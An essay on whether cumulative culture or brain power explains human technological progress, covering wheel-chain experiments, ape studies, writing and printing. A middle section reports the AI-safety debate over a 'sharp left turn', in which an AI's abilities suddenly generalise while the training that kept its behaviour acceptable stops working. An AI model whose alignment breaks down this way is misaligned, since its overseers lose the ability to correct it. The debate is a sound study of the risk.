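Reasoning clearly helped in the totem game, but researchers disagree about whether people must understand a technology to improve it. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested this in Lille in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. Students could slide a weight along each of its four spokes. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to spin, but moving some further out can give it a faster start, so the best arrangement is a compromise.

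Students worked in chains of five, with five attempts each. Everyone after the first could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Over the five generations, the average speed rose from 124 to 146 metres per hour, close to the maximum of about 154. This cut the wheel's time to cover the metre from roughly 29 seconds to 25.

The students' understanding did not improve. Each student saw ten pairs of wheels and judged which wheel in each pair was faster. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last averaged 4.5. In a second set of chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but this didn't lead to faster wheels. Students who inherited a theory about one of the two factors understood that factor better and the other one worse.

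Derex and his collaborators concluded that people can develop complex technology by keeping small improvements, without understanding why they work. But they also noticed that most students had sensible intuitions about where to put the weights and didn't search at random, which probably sped up the improvement.

Osiurak and Reynaud think that explanations of cumulative technology overemphasize social skills and underemphasize *technical reasoning*, the ability to work out how physical objects behave and interact. According to *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, this ability lets people reconstruct a technique instead of copying it blindly, so different learners can arrive at the same good solution.

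The Lyon team repeated the wheel experiment because it suspected a flaw in the test of understanding. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a first-hand account of the work, explains that students in Lille could also answer that there was no difference between the two wheels, which was always wrong. Students who expected the three answers to be equally common might have got about a third of the questions wrong. The team removed this option, wrote new tests and added a control group who never used the wheel. This time, people's understanding improved along with the speed of the wheel.

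The extra option should have lowered scores in every generation, so it doesn't fully explain why the scores in Lille stayed flat. But it would have made the test less sensitive, and a ten-question test could easily miss a small improvement.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version of the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). They used the original ten pairs of wheels without the "no difference" option, and rated each person's written theory from 0 to 4. The theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories tended to go with faster wheels. Scores on the ten pairs were unrelated to theory ratings or wheel speed. They conclude that the ten-pair test measured the wrong ability, because people had practised building wheels, not comparing them.

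That may be part of the explanation, but someone who understands what makes a wheel fast should also be better at picking the faster of two. The improvement in the theories is hard to interpret too. Everyone after the first generation had read the previous person's theory, so some may have copied a good explanation and changed it slightly. If so, the theories would be another product of cumulative culture, and we couldn't tell whether they helped make the wheels faster.

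Brain scans offer some support for the technical-reasoning account. In *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of someone making a tool, teaching how to make one, or just moving objects. Brain areas that earlier studies had linked to technical reasoning were more active during the making and teaching videos. The account also predicted more activity when people saw only a few stages of a tool's construction and had to infer the rest, but the study didn't find this. Bluet and colleagues suspect that these clips were too short for people to work anything out. The study didn't test whether viewers understood the tools better afterwards.

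The wheel is easy to improve without understanding why one arrangement is better than another. Only two factors affect its speed, and people can tell within half a minute whether a change has worked, so they can keep the better arrangement. Selecting good designs this way is much harder when the results take years to appear or depend on many factors at once.

Understanding may also matter more when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses people who prepare manioc, a root crop, by following steps whose purpose they don't know, which works as long as conditions stay the same. But if the usual materials run out, or people need an old tool for a new job, they may have to know why the technique worked before they can adapt it. None of the three wheel experiments changed the wheel or the track partway through a chain, so they can't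 show whether people with better theories would have adapted faster.

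## Whether culture or brains explain the human lead over other apes

Chimpanzees learn techniques such as nut-cracking from one another, but they have never built anything like human technology. If culture alone explains why humans did, human history gives no reason to expect much from better brains. If the explanation is the human brain, which is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, a further improvement might also matter a great deal.

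### People without the local culture

The explorers who died on King William Island and in central Australia had the same kind of brain as the people who lived well there, but lacked their knowledge. Levy describes what the central Inuit did to get through an Arctic winter. They stretched, scraped and moistened caribou skins and sewed them into parkas that held in heat but let moisture out. They wore three different layers of stockings under two kinds of boot. Their snow houses stayed above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, with the walls kept near freezing so they didn't melt. Nobody could have invented all of this alone, and Levy thinks one person might not even have been able to learn it all.

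In Australia, Burke and Wills rejected further help from local Aboriginal people, but their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

Prehistory also suggests that a human brain isn't enough to produce farming or writing. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and writing later still. Early brains may have been somewhat different from ours. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz studied fossil skulls and reported in 2018 that brain shape became fully modern only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Even so, people with modern-shaped brains lived for more than 20,000 years without farming. Climate, as well as culture, probably explains some of the delay, since farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age ended.

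### Toddlers and apes

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging quantities, the children and chimpanzees got about 68 percent right and the orangutans 59 percent. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74 percent right and the apes 33 to 36 percent. Herrmann's team concluded that young children don't reason much better than apes about the physical world, but are far better equipped to learn from other people.

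The social tasks may have been unfair to the apes, because the testers were strangers of another species. The children were also very young. In a 2014 study by Victoria Wobber, Herrmann and others, children matched apes on physical tasks at age two but were ahead at age four, while the apes had barely improved. The children had bigger brains by then, but also two more years of language and teaching, so the study can't separate the two causes.

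Even if Herrmann's conclusion is right, it favours culture over brains less clearly than it seems to, because an unusual talent for learning from others is itself a feature of the human brain.

Levy describes another difference, found in a 1993 experiment. An adult used a rake with its tines facing down to pull in sweets, and many slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat side, which worked better, whereas children tended to copy the adult. Levy infers that copying local methods has generally served humans better than working things out for themselves. But children don't always copy blindly. Infants who see an adult switch on a light with her forehead often do the same, yet György Gergely and his collaborators found in 2002 that far fewer did so if the adult's hands had been busy holding a blanket. The infants seem to have considered the adult's reasons,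 although other researchers have proposed simpler explanations.

### Apes with human culture

Several families and laboratories have experimented with giving apes a human upbringing. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months alongside their son Donald, who was ten months old when she arrived. At first Gua was better than Donald at responding to simple requests. She never learned to say a word, but Donald began to imitate her food barks.

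Chimpanzees' throats and mouths are poorly suited to speech, so later researchers used signs or symbols instead. The most successful case was probably Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate by pressing symbols on a board. At first he learned only by watching researchers try to teach his adoptive mother. When he was eight, he correctly carried out 72 percent of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, compared with 66 percent for a two-year-old girl. But Kanzi didn't go on to tell stories, read or do arithmetic, as children do.

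The best evidence that brains help explain the human lead over other apes comes from apes raised by people. People offered these apes far more of human culture than any wild ape encounters, but the apes absorbed only a little of it. Only a few apes have been raised this way, and none of them lived exactly as a child does.

### Which came first

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that humans occupy a "cognitive niche". Other animals overcome the defences of plants and prey through slow genetic change, but people can work out a trap, a poison or a way of cooking within a lifetime. On this view, reasoning made culture possible, since people had to discover useful things before they could share them.

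Levy thinks reasoning had a smaller role. Some innovations are accidents, and it may take little intelligence to see that one bow shoots better than another. People can also follow useful customs without knowing what they are for. Joseph and Natalie Henrich studied food taboos in Fiji that keep pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating the most toxic fish. They estimated in 2010 that the taboos cut the risk of fish poisoning by 30 percent during pregnancy and 60 percent during breastfeeding. Some women gave a reason other than poisoning, saying that eating shark would give the baby rough skin.

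The *cultural brain hypothesis* holds that brains and culture drove each other's growth. Michael Muthukrishna, Michael Doebeli, Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich simulated this in 2018. The individuals in their model are born, learn by themselves or from others, sometimes move to another group, and then survive or die. A larger brain can hold more useful knowledge, which helps its owner survive, but it takes more energy to grow and maintain.

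Brains in the model usually stop evolving to be larger once the drawbacks of extra size match the benefits. Under a narrow range of conditions, however, brain size and knowledge keep increasing together, because larger brains let a group keep more knowledge, and having more knowledge to copy makes a large brain more useful. This requires accurate copying, an environment in which knowledge brings large benefits, and ancestors who were already fairly good at learning by themselves. It also helps if a few males don't father most of the young.

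These conditions are narrow, which could explain why brains and culture grew so much in only one lineage. The model also predicts that species with larger brains tend to live in larger groups and have longer childhoods. This is roughly true of primates, but other theories of brain evolution predict much the same. So the simulation shows only that brains and culture could have driven each other's growth.

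### Does AI already have what culture gave humans?

Some AI-safety researchers have used the rapid rise of humans to argue that AI could make a similar leap. Nate Soares, of the research institute MIRI, predicted a *sharp left turn*, in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the training that kept its behaviour acceptable stops working. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Quintin Pope rejects the comparison because he thinks the human leap had a cause that doesn't apply to AI.

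In most species, Pope argues, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic change carries over. Human culture let some of that learning survive. He makes a rough estimate of what this was worth:

1. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation.
2. Evolution makes one update in the same time.
3. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

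The estimate assumes a brain update is worth at least as much as a generation of natural selection. Pope considers this assumption cautious, but nobody has measured how the two compare.

Pope thinks AI developers can't expect a similar gain, because they don't run billions of steps of learning and then throw the results away. They do usually train each new model from scratch, but each one uses much more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, reusing all the earlier work perfectly would add only about 11 percent to the newest model's computing power.

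Pope's argument supports the cultural objection less than it might seem to. He agrees that culture caused the human leap, but thinks AI training already has the equivalent. His argument is about how suddenly AI will improve, and it leaves open how far AI could eventually go. He also accepts that AI might improve very fast in other ways, by doing AI research or gathering its own data.

Jan Kulveit, another AI-safety researcher, replied that Pope's history is probably wrong because many animals also pass on information without using genes. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which looks like a lot of brain tissue devoted to learning by watching. If passing on learned information were enough for a takeoff, other species should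 have had one too.

Experiments with insects support Kulveit on this point. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to the closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours in total, and no bee opened one. The researchers then trained some bees and paired them with 15 untrained ones, five of which learned to open the box after at most 13 hours with a trained partner. Edwin van Leeuwen and his collaborators reported a similar result in chimpanzees the same year.

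But even the demonstrators learned the first step only because the researchers temporarily put a reward under the blue tab, help that wild bees wouldn't get. The colony could pass on the skill once some bees had learned it, but probably would never have invented it.

One reader objected to Kulveit's argument, saying that animals can't pass on much general knowledge about the world without language. Kulveit answered that this helps his case, because language is the kind of invention that could arrive suddenly and make many others possible. He thinks culture may have worked like a second evolutionary process, running across many brains, that led to fire, symbols and trade. If so, nobody understands the human takeoff well enough to rule out something similar in AI.

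He also doubted that AI training has little left to gain. In 2023, anything new that a user explained to GPT-4 in one conversation was lost when the next one began. This resembles Pope's own account of how learning is lost at death. Developers can now preserve some of that learning by giving models notes from earlier conversations and training later models on them.

### How much the human takeoff proves

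In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz further objects that Pope's two remaining routes to fast progress look a lot like culture. He compares AIs that do AI research to people working out how to teach other people, and AIs that seek out useful data to people preparing lessons for children. He also asks why many copies of a human-level AI researcher, all running faster than a person, wouldn't speed up progress by orders of magnitude.

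Pope replied in the comments that he had never argued against fast progress. He was disputing the claim that AI's abilities would improve suddenly and its good behaviour would break down at the same time, for the same reasons that caused the human takeoff.

Mowshowitz and Pope also disagree about whether the human takeoff is evidence about AI progress at all. Mowshowitz points out that if civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, people would expect smoother progress from AI, so the actual history should make them expect less smooth progress. Pope replies that a human takeoff was almost certain if some general tendency makes learning systems take off, but he thinks culture made it almost certain even without such a tendency, so we can't infer from the takeoff whether the tendency exists.

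Pope's conclusion follows only if he is nearly sure of his explanation. If there is a 50 percent chance that culture alone made the takeoff certain, and the takeoff otherwise required the general tendency, then the takeoff is twice as likely with the tendency as without it. Someone who started with even odds that the tendency exists should end up two-thirds confident that it does. Kulveit's doubts about the history therefore matter more to this dispute than the logic does.

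### Inventing science without a teacher

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains learn in order to make future AI safer, thinks Pope's account leaves out most of what makes culture grow. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he lists three ingredients: people come up with ideas and pass them on, they select the good ones, and they keep building on what they have selected. He says Pope explains only the first. The bumblebees are consistent with this criticism, since they could pass on a solution but had no way to build up a series of them.

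Byrnes's main example is mathematics. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more, even with no new data. They can do this because they can tell whether an idea makes sense, and they get better at this with practice. Over history, he writes, humans built "the whole edifice of modern math completely from scratch", without a more advanced species to teach them.

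Byrnes himself raises the objection that people judge ideas well only when they get feedback from the real world. Moral philosophy and military strategy, where clear tests are rare, seem to progress slowly. He thinks the objection is partly true but overstated. People need judgment to decide which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean, and some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement.

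A reader of a later essay by Byrnes made a stronger objection, that even bright children who teach themselves have grown up with language, books and adults to imitate. The reader knew of no brilliant person who grew up without human contact, and thought language itself probably took centuries or millennia to develop. Byrnes replied with the case of Nicaraguan Sign Language. Deaf children who had not been taught a sign language created this one, with its own grammar, after new schools brought them together from the late 1970s.

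The example is impressive, but creating the language took a community. The first children arrived with gestures they had used at home, and younger children then made the language more systematic. This shows that human children can start a culture with very little to copy, which no one has seen apes do, but it doesn't show that one brain could do it alone. Byrnes's point about mathematics has the same limit, because each mathematician learned from many others even though humanity as a whole had no teacher.

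Byrnes wrote that AI couldn't yet develop mathematics in this open-ended way. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, but they started from the human mathematical literature, so these results don't show whether they could have built the subject from nothing.

### Feral children

Chollet used feral children, who grow up with little or no human contact, as evidence that intelligence comes from culture. He wrote that they effectively become animals and can no longer learn language when they return to society. The real cases are few and hard to interpret. Authorities in Los Angeles found a girl known as Genie in 1970, after years of near-total isolation. She learned many words but never mastered ordinary grammar. She had also suffered severe abuse and malnutrition, and nobody knows how she would have developed without these.

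In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that such children don't develop normally but disputes what this shows. The brain's visual system also fails to develop properly without light, even though light doesn't contain the instructions for seeing. Ancestral children always had light, so evolution could produce a visual system that relies on it. They also always had other people around, so the brain may rely on company in the same way.

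Yudkowsky adds that if many children had spent their early years in darkness, the eye might have evolved to send the brain practice signals. The retina does something similar before birth, when it produces waves of activity. His argument doesn't show how much of intelligence comes from culture, but it shows that feral children can't settle the question, because a child may need a culture to develop even if most of intelligence comes from the brain.

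### The chimpanzee argument

Yudkowsky also asks anyone who argues that AI can't greatly surpass us why the same argument doesn't prove that humans can't greatly surpass chimpanzees. Chollet says that intelligence depends on its environment and that smarter parts are harder to coordinate. Both points also apply to chimpanzees, but humans still surpassed them by enough to walk on the Moon.

Chollet also points out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all humans have nearly the same brain design. If a new ability needed ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have them all. He concludes that the differences between people are weak evidence of what a different design could do, just as the abilities of the cleverest chimpanzee are weak evidence of what humans can do.

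It is hard to attribute the human lead over other apes entirely to culture, because Gua and Kanzi had a human upbringing and still fell far behind. A defender of the cultural objection can still argue that a brain only has to be good enough to take part in cumulative culture, and that extra brain power beyond that threshold adds little. In that case, the step from human to AI could be small even though the step from ape to human was enormous.

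Yudkowsky argues against a threshold because human ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years despite the disadvantages of larger brains. He infers that each increase brought a larger benefit than the one before. This counts against a threshold well below the modern human brain, but the fossil record can't show what happens above the modern human level, and it reflects benefits to survival and reproduction, not to scientific discovery. The totem experiment didn't test minds above the human level either.

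### Why culture has no fixed share of the credit

It is tempting to ask what percentage of the human lead is due to culture. The question has no single answer if brains and culture multiply each other's effects. Suppose again that performance is brain power times culture. An ape has 1 of each and so scores 1, while a human has 3 units of brain power and 1,000 of culture and scores 3,000. The total gain is 2,999 points, but the credit depends on which factor changes first:

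| Order of change | Gain from the brain | Gain from culture | Brain's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain first | 2 | 2,997 | less than 0.1 percent |
| Culture first | 2,000 | 999 | 67 percent |

Neither order is more correct. The biologist Richard Lewontin made a similar point in 1974 about genes and environments. If two people both lay bricks, we can count each person's bricks to see who built more of the wall, but we can't make that comparison if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks.

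Working with logarithms would give a single answer, attributing about 14 percent of the lead to the brain, but this assumes that brains and culture can change separately. Attempts to raise apes among humans show that apes can't simply acquire 1,000 units of culture, and if the cultural brain hypothesis is right, humans wouldn't have their brains without culture.

Flo Crivello avoids part of this problem by comparing real people, and estimates that the century someone is born in matters far more than their IQ. But those people's brains were all much alike, so the estimate can't show how much a better brain would help.

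We can ask how much performance changes if we vary either culture or brains and hold the other constant. Franklin's crews had human brains but lacked the local culture, and they died. Kanzi, an ape with a human upbringing, stopped at about the level of a toddler. For AI, the useful question is how much more a better mind could do with today's culture. Researchers can answer that one field at a time. In Go, the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players without studying any of their games.

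## What writing and printing did to the pace of progress

Writing and printing greatly improved people's external memory while their brains stayed much the same, which makes them a natural test of the cultural objection. If a shortage of external memory was limiting progress, progress should have sped up when external memory became plentiful. Any lasting acceleration came thousands of years after people began to write. Printing seems to have helped within a century or so, but only in some places.

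### Writing and criticism

Goody and Watt argued in *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963) that writing made systematic criticism possible. When people pass on their history by word of mouth, they forget what no longer matters and adjust the rest to suit their listeners, usually without noticing. The old version disappears, so nobody can compare it with the new one. A written account stays as it was, so later readers can see where it conflicts with other accounts or with their own beliefs. They can also write down their doubts for others to build on.

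Goody and Watt's main example is ancient Greece. The Greeks wrote down Homer's poems between about 750 and 650 BC, and within a century or two Greek writers were attacking the old stories. Hecataeus called them "many and in my opinion ridiculous", and Xenophanes rejected gods who behaved as badly as people. Thucydides later based his history of the war between Athens and Sparta mainly on his own notes and eyewitness accounts.

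Goody and Watt think logic developed in a similar way. A word like "justice" passes quickly in conversation, but once it is written down, people can consider it on its own and try to define it. Goody and Watt also doubt that anyone could have composed arguments as long as Aristotle's without writing, or fully understood them by listening. This is plausible given the limits of working memory.

But their evidence is thin, and they call their generalisations "extremely tentative and hypothetical". Greece also had growing trade, cheap papyrus from Egypt and no strong central government. The historian Geoffrey Lloyd later put more weight on politics, arguing that debates in assemblies and law courts taught Greeks to demand proof from one another. In India, Panini composed a Sanskrit grammar of nearly 4,000 short rules, which students learned by heart. Scholars still disagree about whether he used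 writing to compose it.

Writing didn't always encourage criticism. Goody and Watt cite the ancient Hebrews, who took about six centuries after adopting an alphabet to publish a generally recognised text of the Torah. Until then, most people learned their traditions by listening, and used writing mainly to support memory.

Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found that literacy alone did little for Vai readers' reasoning. This doesn't refute Goody and Watt, who were describing changes in a society over generations. But Greece is their only example of such a change happening without ideas arriving from an earlier literate culture, and one case isn't enough to separate the effect of writing from the effects of trade and politics.

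### A very slow start

People in Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BC. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used world population as a rough measure of technology, because for most of history better techniques fed more people instead of making each person richer. His figures show no acceleration for a long time after writing appeared:

| Period | World population (millions) | Growth over the period |
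|---|---|---|
| 4000 to 3000 BC | 7 to 14 | 100 percent |
| 3000 to 2000 BC | 14 to 27 | 93 percent |
| 2000 to 1000 BC | 27 to 50 | 85 percent |

Estimates of early populations are little better than educated guesses, and most people then lived where nobody could write. Still, sustained growth in income per person began only in the last few centuries, about 5,000 years after the first scripts.

A defender of the cultural objection can reply that early writing was hard to learn. According to Goody's *Literacy in Traditional Societies* (1968), people had to learn at least 600 signs to use even the simplified cuneiform of Assyria, and about as many for Egyptian. Only a few could spend years doing that. This is a reasonable explanation of the delay, but it means that inventing a way to store information wasn't enough, because many people also had to be able to use it.

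The Inca ran one of the largest states of its time without a conventional script. By the early 1500s they ruled perhaps 10 million people and kept records on *khipus*, sets of knotted cords. The position of a group of knots on a cord showed its power of ten, much as the position of a digit does in our numerals. To record 347, a khipu keeper tied three knots near the top of a cord, four further down, and a single long knot with seven turns near the bottom. Gary Urton and Carrie Brezine reported in 2005 that among khipus from Puruchuco, near Lima, the numbers on some were the sums of numbers on others. Officials seem to have added up local accounts and passed the totals to the level above.

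The Inca ran a large state without writing, but they still used external memory in the form of khipus. Researchers disagree about whether khipus could also record stories or speech. In 2017 Sabine Hyland found 95 different signs on two khipus from the village of Collata, which might be enough to represent syllables, but these khipus date from long after the Spanish conquest. The Inca empire lasted only about a century, which is too short to judge how its records affected the pace of invention.

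### How printing changed books

Printing is a better test because it made external memory much cheaper in a few decades. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. Before then, copying a Bible took one man a year, according to lecture slides from Boston University, *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024).

Buringh and van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, estimated how many books Western Europe produced over thirteen centuries. The later part of their series shows the effect of printing:

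| Period | Kind of book | Copies (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1301–1400 | Manuscript | 2.7 |
| 1401–1500 | Manuscript | 5.0 |
| 1454–1500 | Printed | 12.6 |
| 1501–1550 | Printed | 79 |
| 1551–1600 | Printed | 138 |
| 1601–1650 | Printed | 201 |
| 1651–1700 | Printed | 331 |
| 1701–1750 | Printed | 355 |
| 1751–1800 | Printed | 629 |

Europeans produced about 12 times as many books in the sixteenth century as in the fifteenth, counting both manuscripts and printed books. After that, output grew by about 0.8 percent a year, no faster than the average of around 1 percent over the thirteen centuries covered by the data. So printing brought one large jump in output but no lasting increase in its growth rate. The manuscript figures are uncertain because most manuscripts are lost, though Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century* notes that Buringh and van Zanden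 consider their estimates conservative. They also think that both higher literacy and lower prices contributed to the rise after 1450.

Book prices fell for more than a century. In a preliminary paper, *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, Dittmar (2019) estimates an average fall of 2.4 percent a year, or 1.7 percent after allowing for changes in the books themselves. The paper also reports that books often cost a year's wages in 1460 and less than a day's wages by the mid-1500s. These figures can't all describe a typical book, because a fall of 2.4 percent a year reduces a price to about one-eleventh after a century, while a fall from a year's wages to a day's reduces it to less than one 250th. The wage figures probably compare some of the most expensive early books with ordinary later ones.

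Printers also produced different kinds of books. Qiyi Charlotte Zhao argues, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025), that they favoured shorter, simpler works for poorer and less educated readers, and offered more variety because they tried not to compete directly with one another. Binzel, Link and Ramachandran found in *Language, Knowledge and Growth* that the share of titles in everyday languages rather than Latin rose from around 30 percent in 1500 to almost 60 percent in 1600.

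### Eisenstein and Johns

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) is the best-known case for the intellectual effects of printing. One of its main ideas is *typographical fixity*, meaning that printing preserved a text in many identical copies. If each scribe copies the previous scribe's version and adds ten mistakes, the twentieth copy could contain 200. In a printed edition, every copy has the same mistakes, so a reader who finds a mistake can tell all the other readers which page and line to correct.

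Eisenstein also argued that scholars with more books could compare and combine more ideas. Ten books can be paired in 45 ways, and 100 books in 4,950. In 1563 the astronomer Tycho Brahe, then 16, watched Jupiter and Saturn pass close to each other and compared the date with the predictions in two sets of printed tables. The older tables were wrong by about a month, and the newer ones, based on Copernicus's work, by a few days. He later spent decades collecting better observations.

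Adrian Johns disputed the idea that printing made texts fixed in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). Early printed books were full of errors, and printers often copied one another's work without permission, so readers couldn't assume that a book contained what its author had written. Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published an edition of the astronomer John Flamsteed's star observations against his wishes, and he was so angry that in 1716 he burned about 300 of the 400 copies. Johns concluded that print became trustworthy only because printers, booksellers and scholars worked for generations to make it so.

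Eisenstein replied that she had been comparing printing with copying by hand, not with perfection. She seems to be right on that narrower point, because even a careless printer could produce hundreds of nearly identical copies, which no scribe could do. But Johns's evidence weakens the claim that the printing press led automatically to progress, because readers needed to know which books to believe, and having more books made that harder.

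### Did cities with presses grow faster?

Economists have had trouble finding any effect of printing on whole economies. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, for instance, found no growth in English productivity before 1600, although William Caxton had set up a press in England in 1476. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), Dittmar looked at cities instead, using population growth as a sign of prosperity because prosperous cities attracted migrants.

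Printing presses had operated in 205 European cities by 1500. Between 1500 and 1600, these cities grew about 20 percentage points more than similar cities without a press, though they had not grown significantly faster, in the statistical sense, between 1400 and 1500. This suggests that presses helped cities grow, but printers looking for customers might have picked cities that were about to prosper anyway.

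To deal with this problem, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz. Printers needed a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony to cast good type, and at first only a few men in Mainz knew how to do it. They and their apprentices carried the secret outwards, so cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early, whatever their prospects. The method, known as *instrumental variables*, has two steps:

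1. Use distance from Mainz to predict which cities would have a press by 1500, taking account of things like size, ports and rivers.
2. Check whether the cities with a higher predicted chance of having a press grew faster afterwards.

Distance from Mainz separates cause from selection only if it affected growth solely through printing. Dittmar found that this distance was not clearly connected with growth before printing but was afterwards. He also tried distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant result.

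With this method, Dittmar's estimate of the advantage rises to 78 percentage points. That would mean printing accounted for 68 percent of all city growth in the period, against 18 percent under the simpler comparison. The larger estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 1 percent extra growth to more than 200 percent.

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, doubts that distance from Mainz determined who could print. By 1480 more than 120 cities had presses, so a city far from Mainz could often get the technology from somewhere nearer. Zhao also simulated outcomes that depended entirely on distance from one random point, and found that distance from a second, irrelevant point appeared to explain them in 94 percent of trials. When Zhao reran a well-known analysis of the spread of Protestantism, replacing distance from Luther's Wittenberg with distance from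 25 other places, 24 of them seemed to matter, and being close to Rome appeared to make a city more likely to turn Protestant.

Zhao's reruns concern Protestantism, not city growth, so they don't show that Dittmar's result is wrong. But they are a good reason not to rely on the figure of 78. The estimate of 20 points doesn't depend on distance, but is still open to the objection that printers chose promising cities. *Tradition Meets Innovation* (Wegmueller and Sussman, 2025) supports that objection with evidence that demand influenced where printers went. Within the Holy Roman Empire, cities with many monasteries adopted printing at more than twice the rate of cities with few.

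The benefit also seems to have depended on what people did with print. In Dittmar's data, the growth advantage was very large in ports but too small elsewhere to distinguish from chance. He thinks merchants gained most, because printers sold them hundreds of manuals on arithmetic, exchange rates and bookkeeping. The earliest known printed mathematics book, published in Treviso in 1478, was for young people going into trade.

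*Knowledge and Growth* (Queiró 2018) found something similar using library records of 5.5 million books published between 1450 and 1800. It compared each city with itself over time, which rules out permanent advantages, such as a good harbour, as the explanation. Cities tended to grow after their printers produced more books, and books on technology and finance had the strongest link with growth. Books on religion, literature and science as a whole had no reliable link, though those on chemistry and geology did. Only 12 percent of the records gave a subject, and a city that was already developing new industries might have bought more technical books. But if books had been only a sign of wealth or literacy, religious and literary titles should have predicted growth too.

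City growth isn't the same as progress in knowledge, so Dittmar (2019) studied scholars. Payrolls from seven Italian universities show that the median professor earned about as much as a skilled worker before printing and about twice as much afterwards. Pay rose most in scientific subjects, which also took up a growing share of courses. These changes began before the Reformation and before Europeans reached the Americas, so neither event can have started them.

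### Printing in China, Korea and the Ottoman Empire

China had printing centuries before Europe. The oldest surviving printed book with a date is a copy of the *Diamond Sutra* from 868, and Bi Sheng was making movable type from baked clay in the 1040s. Most Chinese printers kept carving whole pages into wooden blocks, which suited a script with thousands of characters and let them print more copies whenever someone wanted them. Books became cheap, and the Jesuit missionary Matteo Ricci, who lived in China around 1600, was struck by how little they cost.

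Printing may well have helped China under the Song dynasty (960–1279), which was probably the most technologically advanced society of its time. But progress there didn't keep accelerating, even though people could store and copy knowledge cheaply for centuries. China is the hardest of these three cases to reconcile with the idea that a lack of external memory was the main limit on progress.

Korean printers were using metal type by the thirteenth century. The oldest surviving book printed this way, the Buddhist text *Jikji*, dates from 1377, nearly 80 years before Gutenberg's Bible. But the royal court controlled much of the printing and typically ordered small editions for officials and scholars. In the 1440s King Sejong introduced an alphabet of 28 letters, which would have been far easier to set in type than Chinese characters, but educated Koreans continued to write mainly in Chinese.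 Korea had the technology but no mass market for books, so its history is weak evidence of what cheap books would have done there.

In the Ottoman Empire, Jewish printers worked in Constantinople by 1493, but İbrahim Müteferrika didn't publish the first book from his Ottoman Turkish press until 1729, and he had printed only 17 titles by 1742. Historians used to blame the delay on bans by two sultans, but Kathryn Schwartz argued in 2017 that the evidence for these bans is weak. Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin suggest instead that Ottoman rulers depended on religious scholars for their legitimacy and had little reason to allow a technology that threatened those scholars' influence. Many readers may also have preferred manuscripts. The long delay is consistent with the view that printing matters, but the press changed little for decades after it arrived.

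### What else Europe had

*On the Birth of Science as We Know It* (DeLong, 2026) lists printing as one of several forces that strengthened one another in Europe. Divided elites competed for status, which made being right more worthwhile. Craftsmen built instruments that let people test ideas, and the religious climate often favoured studying nature. Printing connected scholars to one another and to the public, and institutions made it easier to settle what was true.

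The Italian salaries fit this account, because rulers and universities competed to hire well-known scholars, and print made scholars well known. Dittmar found that scientific activity grew most where cities had printing as well as universities and political competition. Before printing, universities and political competition had done little for science. Competition between printers also lowered book prices, which fell by 25 percent in a city when one more printing firm opened there, according to an article by Dittmar and Skipper Seabold for LSE Business Review.

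Nobody can rerun European history without one of these forces, so a list like DeLong's is hard to test. China's history suggests that cheap copying wasn't enough, but China differed from Europe in many other ways.

### More books for the same readers

Brains can't explain why progress in Europe sped up after 1450, because they hardly changed in so short a time. Better storage and copying of information are probably part of the explanation, which supports the claim that culture accounts for most human achievement. But brains could still have limited progress.

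Scholars soon complained that they had too much to read. In 1545 the Swiss naturalist Conrad Gessner published a catalogue of about 10,000 works and lamented the "confusing and harmful abundance of books". Authors and printers responded with indexes, summaries and reference works, which helped people find the right page but did not help them read it faster.

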